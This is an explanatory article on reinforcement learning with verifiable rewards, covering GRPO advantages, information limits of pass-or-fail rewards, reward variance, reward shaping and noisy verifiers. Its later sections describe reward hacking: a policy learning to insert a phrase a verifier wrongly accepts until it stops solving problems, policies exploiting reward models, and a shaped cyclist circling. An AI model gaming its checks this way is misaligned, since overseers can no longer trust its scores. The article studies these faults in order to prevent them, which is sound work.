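# Reward clarity and reinforcement learning: why tasks with measurable success signals improve faster

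## What a reward signal is and what makes one clear

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system tries a task, something scores the attempt with a number, and a training program adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The method produced the programs that beat the best human players at Go and, since late 2024, the "reasoning" language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. In both cases a computer could do the scoring without human help. Many researchers think this helped, and that AI improves fastest at tasks where a program can tell success from failure, such as games, competition mathematics, formal proof and code with tests.

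In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei named the claim "verifier's law" and wrote that the ease of training AI to do a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is". Andrej Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that AI improves quickly at mathematics and code but lags in creative work, strategic work, and tasks that depend on context and common sense.

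Wei attaches a bolder prediction to the law, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. For solvable problems that meet all five of the essay's criteria for verifiability, Wei expects this within the next few years. Even with that deadline, the prediction is hard to refute, because a problem that nobody has yet solved may have no solution. The law's claim about ease of training is easier to test, though not as a literal proportion, because nobody has a unit for ease or for verifiability. Researchers can instead test whether training tends to go faster when success is made easier to measure and everything else stays the same.

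### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to probabilities it computes. The model is therefore a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. An *attempt* is one complete try at a task, from the prompt to the final answer, and its *reward* is the number it receives. Training changes the model's parameters so that attempts with high rewards become more probable.

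Unlike imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce text that people wrote, reinforcement learning does not require anyone to show the model a correct solution. However, the model must find some successes by chance before training has anything to reinforce.

The usual recipe for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it, and by March 2026 *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) could call it the de facto algorithm for training on automatically checked answers. The idea behind it is that a reward means little in isolation. A correct answer to a question the policy always gets right carries no news. So GRPO has the policy attempt the same question several times and compares each attempt with its siblings:

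advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets two right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The training program then nudges the parameters to make every token in the two correct attempts more likely and every token in the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the attempts' advantages.

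This is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore discourages a good first step if the attempt later went wrong, and encourages a mistake if the attempt still reached the right answer. These errors tend to cancel out only over many attempts. Meanwhile, GRPO limits the size of each update in two ways. It removes the incentive to change an output's probability further once it has moved too far from its old value, and it applies a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model.

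A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. With one correct attempt in eight, that attempt's advantage is about +2.65 and the failures get −0.38 each. The exact figures depend on the group's size and on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by seven instead of eight in the first example gives +1.62 and −0.54. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question in that round.

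### Learned rewards and computed rewards

The dispute over reward clarity is about where the rewards come from, which does not affect this arithmetic. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with scores from a second neural network, whereas DeepSeek later trained its reasoning models using GRPO with answer checks.

The older source of reward is human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts these choices, and then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the standard formula. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is each response's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).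 If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, because only the gaps matter. The reward in RLHF is therefore an estimate of preference, fitted to the choices of people who disagree with one another, and the policy may learn to produce outputs that the reward model overrates.

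Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model's estimate with a computation. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the two using examples. A reward model scoring an explanation of opportunity cost has to weigh clarity, completeness and helpfulness. But a few lines of code can score an answer to "what is the sum of all primes below 20?" by extracting the final number and comparing it with 77. Code can also score a function that computes Fibonacci numbers by running it and checking that inputs 0, 1 and 10 return 0, 1 and 55. The *verifier* is whatever automatically decides whether a response is correct, such as an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker.

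The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the method was nearly called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name fit poorly because a coding problem has many correct solutions, and a verifier only has to recognise one, without a stored copy of the answer. Researchers had tried versions of the idea on language models since 2022, and Lambert says that rewarding a system for being right is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 that it could work at scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then published a recipe and presented a model whose accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the rest of the industry followed. By December 2025, Karpathy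 was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of building a language model, in a review of the year that Willison (2025) quotes.

DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for mathematics and code because it had seen policies learn to exploit them in long training runs. It still used them for helpfulness and safety, where it had no verifier. Liu and colleagues likewise regard reward models and verifiers as complements. They write that a verifier's reward is usually less noisy, but successes may be rare, and a correct answer is only a narrow part of what people want from a response.

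### Five properties of a clear reward

A computed reward can still be a poor one. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result correlates closely with true quality, and scores can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. Tasks often have only some of these properties, so "verifiable" is a less tidy category than the law suggests.

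A fixed pass-or-fail checker can be perfectly accurate only on tasks where people agree about the right response. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this. When people disagree, the same answer to the same prompt earns a different reward depending on who judges it, and the variance of this noise in the reward is proportional to the disagreement. Hiring more judges would estimate the average opinion more precisely but wouldn't remove the disagreement.

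RLVR requires agreement on what counts as success but not a unique solution, as Helen Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. A poem that must satisfy a list of formal constraints has no single right answer, yet a program can check many such constraints at once. Nor does a definite answer make a question suitable for RLVR, since finding out whether a certain reaction will produce a certain substance takes a laboratory.

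Speed and parallel checking matter because training takes so many attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. A person grading one a minute would need about 89,000 hours, more than forty years of full-time work. Toner points out that with human graders, the policy gets only as many attempts as a company can pay people to grade, and hard problems need expensive graders. With automatic grading, the main limit is computing power, which the large AI companies have been buying in large amounts.

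An automatic reward signal can still be slow. The software engineering tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* had tests, but the paper reports that evaluation took so long that the company made only limited use of reinforcement learning on them, with no large gain over the previous model. *RLVP* (2026) describes a similar bottleneck in training on formal theorems, where costly graphics processors sat almost idle while a proof checker on ordinary processors went through each step. Its remedy is to run many checkers in parallel because each one is slow.

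Low noise means that the verifier measures success accurately. People may agree on what a correct program does and still write tests that miss a bug. A wrong attempt that earns the reward is a *false positive*. A correct attempt that the verifier rejects, say because the policy wrote "seventy-seven" where the checker expected digits, is a *false negative*. A subtler problem can occur even in the prime-number example. If a response makes two arithmetic errors that cancel out, it will still end in 77, and the verifier will reward the whole response, including the errors.

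Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack the last property, graded scores, because their answers are either right or wrong. Wei suggests averaging over many problems to get a smooth number. That works for comparing two models, but it does not help GRPO choose between two failed attempts at the same problem, whereas partial credit does. If eight programs all fail a ten-test suite, some passing seven tests and others two, an all-or-nothing reward scores them the same and the update is zero. If the reward is instead the share of tests passed, the programs that pass seven get positive advantages, so training favors them. However, the policy may then settle on programs that pass only the easy tests.

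### The cost of checking and the cost of solving

All this assumes that checking an answer takes less work than producing it. This is clearly true of sudoku, where a solver may have to try and abandon many candidates, while a checker only confirms that each of the nine rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Checking is often easier in web research too. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted how many tool calls AI models needed to find an answer online and how many they needed to verify a proposed one. Verifying took fewer calls on most tasks, and the gap grew as the questions got harder.

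Other tasks are about as hard to check as to do. Wei's example is the sum of two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious way to check is to add them again. Some claims take far more work to check than to make. It takes one sentence to say that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for the general population would take years. An essay full of factual assertions also takes more work to check than to write, though the difference is smaller.

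How easy a task is to check depends partly on the checker's tools. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models were good at verification, relative to their skill at solving, on sudoku, 3SAT logic puzzles and two sets of maths problems. It contrasts these with multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers), which it describes as having no shortcut for checking. But a program can check the answer by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of numbers and comparing the results. This takes much less work than redoing the multiplication and, after a few repeats, exposes almost any error.

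People can also make checking easier by preparing for it. With an answer key, grading a competition problem means comparing two numbers, and checking the 900-digit sum becomes trivial too. With a good test suite, nobody has to read the code. Someone solves the problem or writes the tests once, and training reuses that work to check a great many attempts. Lambert notes that RLVR can involve hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few questions, so the preparation saves a lot of work. Some tasks can't be fully prepared for in this way. Wei observes that a list of famous Dutch footballers would help to check answers to "name a Dutch soccer player" but would not settle every case.

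An answer key works only for problems whose answers somebody already knows. A proof checker, or a program that measures how fast code runs, needs only a statement of what counts as success, so it can reward a solution that no human has found.

### Rival explanations for fast progress

If preparation can create a clear reward, then clarity is partly a result of investment. This makes verifier's law hard to test, because companies write tests and collect answer keys for tasks they already care about. Toner believes that automatic grading is the main reason reasoning models do so well at mathematics and code, but lists other reasons: step-by-step thinking helps in those subjects, success there impresses people, coding earns a lot of money, and AI companies are full of programmers who know what good code looks like. Any of these could speed up progress independently of the reward.

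The effect of training data is harder to separate from the effect of a clear reward. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes its base model's ability to produce plausible candidate solutions to the large amount of mathematics and code it was trained on before reinforcement learning began, so data could also explain faster improvement on these tasks. However, *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which models the economics of AI across tasks, suggests that verifiable tasks may accumulate training data faster because they are verifiable. If so, some of the data advantage is part of the reward's effect, and a study that adjusted for data would understate that effect.

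The evidence for the law may also reflect which kinds of progress get measured. Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. The same essay observes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the record of solved benchmarks would consist of verifiable tasks even if models had improved equally at other tasks. A model might have improved just as much at giving career advice without a benchmark to show it.

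Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim, but none fully rules out these rival explanations. Mathematical theory can show that a clearer signal speeds up learning under stated assumptions, though it doesn't show how well those assumptions fit real training. Case histories of games, proofs and program search show how far a system can get with a good verifier, but the same project has seldom been run without one. The cleanest evidence comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers train the same model on the same problems and change only the reward. These experiments are usually small, because few groups can afford to repeat a frontier training run with a worse reward. Comparisons across whole domains include frontier systems, but the domains also differ in money, data and visibility. Reports from deployed systems come closest to the work people want done, though companies choose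 which results to publish.

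## Theory: how much a model can learn from each attempt

A pass-or-fail reward is easy to interpret but carries very little information. A policy may write ten thousand tokens of reasoning and get back a single 1 or 0, whereas a model that learns by imitation gets a correction at every token. RLVR made DeepSeek's model far better at competition mathematics, even though this comparison suggests it should learn very slowly. Theory can explain much of this result. It also shows that verifier's law applies only when the policy sometimes succeeds, because even a perfect verifier is useless to a policy that never does.

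### The most a pass-or-fail reward can convey

Information theory measures an outcome by how surprising it is. An outcome with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a one-in-a-thousand event about ten. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a success carries log₂(1/p) bits and a failure log₂(1/(1 − p)). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information in one attempt's reward:

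H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

An attempt provides at most 1 bit on average, at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, a success provides 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail and each failure provides only about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt. The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the policy solves 99% of the time also provides an average of 0.08 bits.

The weaker the policy, the greater the advantage of showing it the right answer over grading its guess. If only one answer is correct, seeing it provides log₂(1/p) bits each time, where p is the policy's chance of guessing it. At p = 0.01, that is about eighty times the average from grading a guess, while at p = 0.5 the two are equal.

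### The comparison with pretraining

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text before they use reinforcement learning. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two stages in his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 16 bits of information. This drops to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 bits for most of pretraining, when the model can also use the preceding text. Ord checks this against rough figures for GPT-4. A trillion parameters can hold about 30 trillion bits, and the model trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

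In reinforcement learning, Ord argues, a pass-or-fail reward at the end of an attempt supplies less information per token as attempts get longer. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each competition problem, and its May 2025 update used about 23,000, so such a reward supplies less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For long agent tasks, such as software jobs that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens, which would lower the rate to less than 1 bit per million.

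The total information from a whole training run is small too. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines counts one bit for each of the 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in training, which comes to about two-thirds of a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, a model would get the same amount from pretraining on about a dozen novels.

Ord cautions that these numbers are ceilings on what a model could learn, and a higher ceiling in pretraining doesn't guarantee that the model learns more there. Scoring partial success would raise the ceiling for reinforcement learning, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of a finely graded score. Ord also notes that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is relevant to almost nothing. Ord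 accepts that the argument may be much weaker than it first seems, but still thinks a ratio near a million probably matters in practice and expects it to lead to narrower gains.

### When the policy learns nothing from a group

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. If each of eight independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

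| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 0.8% |

Mixed groups differ in how much they move the policy. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for pass-or-fail rewards the update equals

σ × (average direction of the correct attempts − average direction of the incorrect ones)

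where an attempt's direction is the change in parameters that would make it more likely, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With k successes among G attempts, σ is √(k(G − k))/G. For eight attempts this is 0.5 with four successes, 0.43 with two and 0.33 with one. A lone success gets a much larger advantage than a success in an evenly split group (+2.65 against +1), but it is only one attempt in eight. Other things equal, the whole update is about a third smaller.

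Uniform groups are common. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to measured solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection and found that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect. Such groups use as much computing power as any others. They can also pull the policy slightly back toward the reference model, since GRPO's penalty for drifting from that model still applies. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 problems that it had always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates.

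This is why a clear reward helps only if the starting model sometimes succeeds. A model that drew tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 would hit a particular three-token answer about once in 10¹⁵ tries. At that rate, all 5.3 million of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's attempts would almost certainly have failed, and grading them with a perfect answer key would have made no difference. Pretraining raises the success rate enough for the model to learn from the reward.

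It is also why developers tune the difficulty of training problems. *DRIFT* (2026) describes one method for this and defines medium difficulty as the range in which at least 80% of groups are mixed. For groups of eight, that means success rates between about 18% and 82%. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, generates extra groups and discards the uniform ones. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes predicting a problem's difficulty first, because DAPO uses compute to generate the groups it discards.

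Another remedy is to make more attempts at hard problems. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a 50% success rate, a group needs 11 attempts to get 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give, but at a 5% success rate it needs 69. The right difficulty also changes during training, because a policy that improves on a problem eventually gets it right nearly every time. The final gains in reliability therefore take many attempts, since at a 99% success rate only 8% of groups contain a failure to learn from.

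In practice, developers have to estimate success rates from samples, and the estimates are poor. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 1,023 maths problems, using groups of eight attempts. They set aside 218 problems that had earned no reward in training, but the model solved 116 of them at least once when given 128 further attempts at each. When they identified the hard problems twice, with 8 to 16 attempts per problem each time, the two lists shared only 63% to 73% of their combined entries. They also retested a set of hard problems that earlier researchers had called unlearnable. The model improved on these at roughly a third of its rate on problems labelled learnable. Rare successes were therefore enough for slow progress, though the cause of the gap in speed remains unknown.

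### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Limits similar to those for pass-or-fail rewards also apply to rewards on a continuous scale, including those from reward models. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training speed also depends on *reward variance*, which measures how far apart the rewards are for responses the policy is likely to write.

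Suppose a policy can give four responses to a prompt:

| Response | How often the policy gives it | True quality | Accurate reward | Inaccurate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 45% | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 45% | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| Terrible | almost never | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.2 |

The accurate reward ranks all six pairs of responses correctly, and the inaccurate one correctly ranks only the three that include the excellent response. Both rewards range from 0 to 1, but nearly all of the accurate reward's range separates the other responses from one that the policy almost never gives. The accurate reward's variance under this policy is about 0.00004, compared with 0.083 for the inaccurate reward. If training follows the exact slope of the average reward and each response has its own adjustable parameter, true quality at first rises about 34 times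 as fast under the inaccurate reward.

The general theorem gives a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount. The bound is a constant times V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. This holds for both the training reward and true quality. When variance is low, the objective is flat, so small changes to the policy barely alter the average reward and the gradient is small. The hard part of the proof is showing that the slope can't suddenly steepen once training starts.

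The theorem assumes that the policy turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do. It also assumes infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training takes finite steps and estimates the gradient from samples. The bound's constant depends on the maximum response length and on how sensitive the model's outputs are to changes in its parameters. If that sensitivity grew a lot during training, the bound would weaken.

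A second theorem generalizes the comparison in the table under the stricter assumption that each possible response has its own parameter, so learning about one response reveals nothing about similar ones. For any starting policy, there is then a perfectly accurate reward that takes arbitrarily long to improve true quality. There is also an almost completely inaccurate reward that improves it in a time proportional to 1/q, where q is the starting probability of some sufficiently good response, provided that the penalty for drifting is small. The theorem shows only that such rewards exist, not that accurate rewards are usually slow. Both fast and slow rewards exist at almost every level of accuracy.

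Razin and colleagues note that the analysis applies to any source of reward, including verifiers. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. This is another reason the starting policy must sometimes succeed. The bound is loose, so although a 25-fold drop in variance raises the minimum time only about threefold, the true slowdown could be much larger.

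Multiplying the rewards until they are far enough apart would remove much of the accurate reward's disadvantage in the table. GRPO does something similar when it divides by the group's standard deviation. But real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, so scaling up a weak signal also scales up the sampling noise. Razin and colleagues report that scaling did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments.

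Their main experiment trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model in place of human judgement as the measure of true quality. Five weaker reward models correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses, but training on them improved true quality faster than training on a perfectly accurate reward whose scores the researchers had compressed into a narrow range. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the weaker models even worked better than training on the true measure itself. Across the five weaker models and the compressed reward, the gain in true quality after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only six rewards, one of which the researchers built to demonstrate the effect. The weaker models' advantage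 was also temporary, since longer training on them made true quality level off sooner and could make it fall.

A good reward must therefore rank the current policy's attempts correctly and give them well-separated scores. A third theorem shows that the best reward can depend on the starting policy, so a test suite that helps a strong coding model may be nearly useless for training a weak one. In best-of-N, however, a simpler method that generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores.

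### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

If successes are too rare, a designer can add rewards for partial progress. This is called reward shaping, and it easily goes wrong. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

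The arithmetic is simple. Suppose every move costs 1 point and a move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Going forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the cyclist can repeat this forever. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of bonus avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

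F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 and potentials that rise by 3 at each step towards the goal, going forward earns 3 and going back loses 3. The detour now costs 2 points, exactly as it did without any bonuses.

The best policy stays the same because the bonuses cancel. Each state's potential is added when the policy enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so over a whole attempt only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the total score changes by −Φ(start), whatever the policy did in between. Every policy's expected score from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

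This cancellation limits what potential-based shaping can do for language models. Basic GRPO uses only each attempt's total reward and subtracts the group's average from it. All attempts in a group start from the same prompt, so with γ = 1 the shaping bonus shifts their totals equally, and subtracting the average removes it. Shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps.

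Rewarding the share of tests passed does change GRPO's updates, but it lacks the guarantee. For example, one coding policy might pass all ten tests 30% of the time and none otherwise, while another always passes exactly seven. The first scores higher if only complete success counts (0.3 to 0), but the second scores higher on the average share of tests passed (0.7 to 0.3).

The ideal potential for a state is the reward that the best policy could expect from there on. An agent given this potential could recognize a good next step immediately, but anyone who could calculate it would already have solved the task. In 2003 Eric Wiewiora proved that, for several algorithms that learn a value for each action in each state, shaping with a potential produces the same updates as adding that potential to the starting values. Shaping supplies what the designer already knows, much as pretraining gives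 a language model a better start. Designers who can't express their knowledge as a potential often add bonuses directly, without the guarantee that the best policy will stay the same. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on such bonuses.

### Why so few bits can be enough

Automatic rewards partly explain the puzzle because a verifier can grade millions of attempts. Each new round comes from the updated policy, so the feedback addresses the mistakes it makes now. But the rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's millions of attempts still added up to less than a megabyte of information, so a small amount of feedback must also have been enough to improve the model substantially.

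A few bits can make a large difference when the policy already has the useful behaviour and only needs to use it more often. Picking one strategy from a thousand takes ten bits, even if describing it would take thousands of words. Similarly, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that picking the best of eight finished models by their scores conveys at most three bits about the verifier, yet the best and the worst may score very differently. A few bits do not always make a large difference, however. In one artificial task, *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proves that each extra unit of expected reward requires at least 2.9 bits about a hidden quantity.

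The bits in a reward also bear directly on the goal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, argues that most of the information in pretraining is noise for any one task. It also argues that reinforcement learning works only on strong base models because rewards provide enough bits to adjust them but far too few to teach a language from scratch. According to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), features that help the policy succeed occur together with high rewards over many attempts, while the effects of irrelevant features average out. A model that imitates a worked solution cannot distinguish the two kinds of features and has to learn both.

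The researchers tested this by letting training adjust only a handful of numbers in a model with about 7.6 billion parameters. With 13 adjustable numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 76% to 91%, while imitating worked solutions raised it to 83%. Elsewhere the paper lists the model at 88% before this training, so part of the gain may depend on how the researchers prompted and scored it. The model may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. On harder competition problems, though, adjusting 13 numbers raised its score from 30% to 54.5%, which fits the idea that the model already had most of the skill.

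Finally, a reward can reinforce attempts that are better than any human example, because a verifier scores each attempt without comparing it to what people have done. A model that imitates people has less to copy as it approaches the best of them, and Ord expects its progress to slow there. He points out that DeepMind's Atari and Go programs passed through the human range without slowing down. However, a policy must try a better method before it can be rewarded for it.

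Theory cannot show how much of the available information real models extract. H(p) is an upper limit, and GRPO probably falls well short of it because it applies one number to thousands of tokens, regardless of which ones mattered. Thinking Machines found that training about 3 million added parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion in a model, which is what one would expect if the model had little to learn. But 3 million parameters can hold far more than the 320,000 bits that the rewards in one of these experiments could supply, so the result doesn't show how many bits the model absorbed. Researchers are trying to get more information from the same attempts, for instance through self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

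The formulas also treat each problem separately. H(p) measures how much an attempt reveals about success on one problem, but a useful model has to solve problems outside its training set. How much training on one problem raises the success rate on others depends on the network and its pretraining, and researchers have to measure it experimentally.

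## Theory: what happens when the reward is noisy or measures the wrong thing

The results so far mostly assume that each attempt gets the reward it deserves. This assumption can fail in two ways. The verifier may misapply the criterion its designer chose, as when an answer checker rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Or the verifier may apply the criterion correctly, but the criterion is only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes these faults because a better checker does not fix a bad criterion. For example, Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

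Which fault applies can depend on the designer's intended criterion. For example, the answer of 77 reached through two cancelling errors is a false positive only if that criterion was valid reasoning.

### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of incorrect attempts and rejects 30% of correct ones, and that these mistakes are random, depending only on whether the attempt is correct. Correct attempts then earn 0.7 on average and incorrect ones 0.1. A perfect verifier would separate them by 1 point, and this one separates them by 0.6. In general,

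average reward = f₊ + (1 − f₊ − f₋) × r

where f₊ is the false-positive rate, f₋ is the false-negative rate, and r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant f₊. What remains is the difference between correct and incorrect attempts:

J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect attempts equally often, and negative for one that accepts incorrect attempts more often. A verifier can be accurate and still have a J of 0. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a verifier that rejects every attempt judges 90% of them correctly, but the policy learns nothing from it.

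GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the expected advantage of a correct attempt exceeds that of an incorrect one by J/σ. For the verifier with J = 0.6, the damage depends heavily on how often the policy succeeds:

| Success rate | Advantage gap, perfect verifier | Advantage gap, noisy verifier | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.05 | 1.30 | 13% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.22 | 61% |
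| 10% | 3.33 | 1.64 | 49% |
| 1% | 10.05 | 1.95 | 19% |

On the problem with a 1% success rate, false positives outnumber genuine successes by about fourteen to one. On the problem with a 99% success rate, nearly all the attempts the verifier rejects are correct.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this gap into an equation for the course of training. If p is the share of incorrect attempts at a problem and η is the step size, then in the simplest case

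rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J has a fixed sign, so accuracy climbs towards 100% if J is positive and falls towards 0% if J is negative. At J = 0, accuracy drifts according to which attempts happen to land in each group. As long as J stays above zero, noise therefore affects how fast the policy learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches. Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps, though by their equation the slowdown varies with the success rate, as the table shows.

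The equation also predicts that, for the same J, false positives do more harm than false negatives when the success rate is below 50%, and less harm when it is above 50%. A verifier that rejects 70% of correct attempts and one that accepts 70% of incorrect attempts both have J = 0.3, if they make no other errors. Rad and colleagues trained a coding model that started with a success rate of 12.8%. At that rate, the advantage gap is 1.56 with the false negatives and only 0.68 with the false positives. The model's success rate never rose much above 20%, and false positives did more harm in that range.

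### Fixed budgets and drift penalties

The proof makes strong assumptions. It groups all possible answers to a problem into a few recurring types and treats each problem separately. It assumes very small training steps, an average over unlimited attempts sampled from the current policy, and a starting policy that gets some attempts right. The main result also assumes unlimited training time and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

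A real training run stops after a fixed budget, so slower learning means lower final accuracy. With a drift penalty, a noisy reward lowers final accuracy however long training runs. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model until this pull balances the push from the reward, which is weaker when J is smaller. Suppose a policy starts at 50% accuracy and would settle at 80% with the penalty and a perfect verifier. With the verifier that has 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, it would settle at about 70%, according to the equation. When J is negative, the penalty helps by keeping the policy from collapsing completely.

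*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that theories of this kind average over tasks, so a test suite could have a high J overall but a J near zero on the few problems with the weakest tests. J also does not explain every improvement. Random rewards, for which J is zero, have produced large gains for one model on a maths benchmark, and Gupta and Joshi report that researchers still disagree about why.

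### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A policy can't exploit a random error, because nothing in the attempt predicts it, but it can exploit an error that depends on a feature of the output. For example, a verifier might accept any answer containing a certain stock phrase and otherwise make no mistakes. Suppose the policy solves 20% of its problems and uses the phrase in 1% of its attempts, whether or not they are correct. The false-positive rate is then 1%, so J is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, even though the policy can exploit the error.

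But attempts with the phrase always earn 1, while the others earn 0.2 on average, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every attempt contains it, every attempt earns the reward, so the false-positive rate is 100% and J falls to 0. The policy then stops learning to solve problems. If the trigger replaces the solution, as an empty answer does, accuracy also collapses.

False negatives are usually less dangerous than false positives, even when they depend on the output. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English, but it still had to get the answers right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck, 2026) found that in arithmetic training, systematic false negatives acted much like random noise, while systematic false positives caused anything from a plateau to a collapse.

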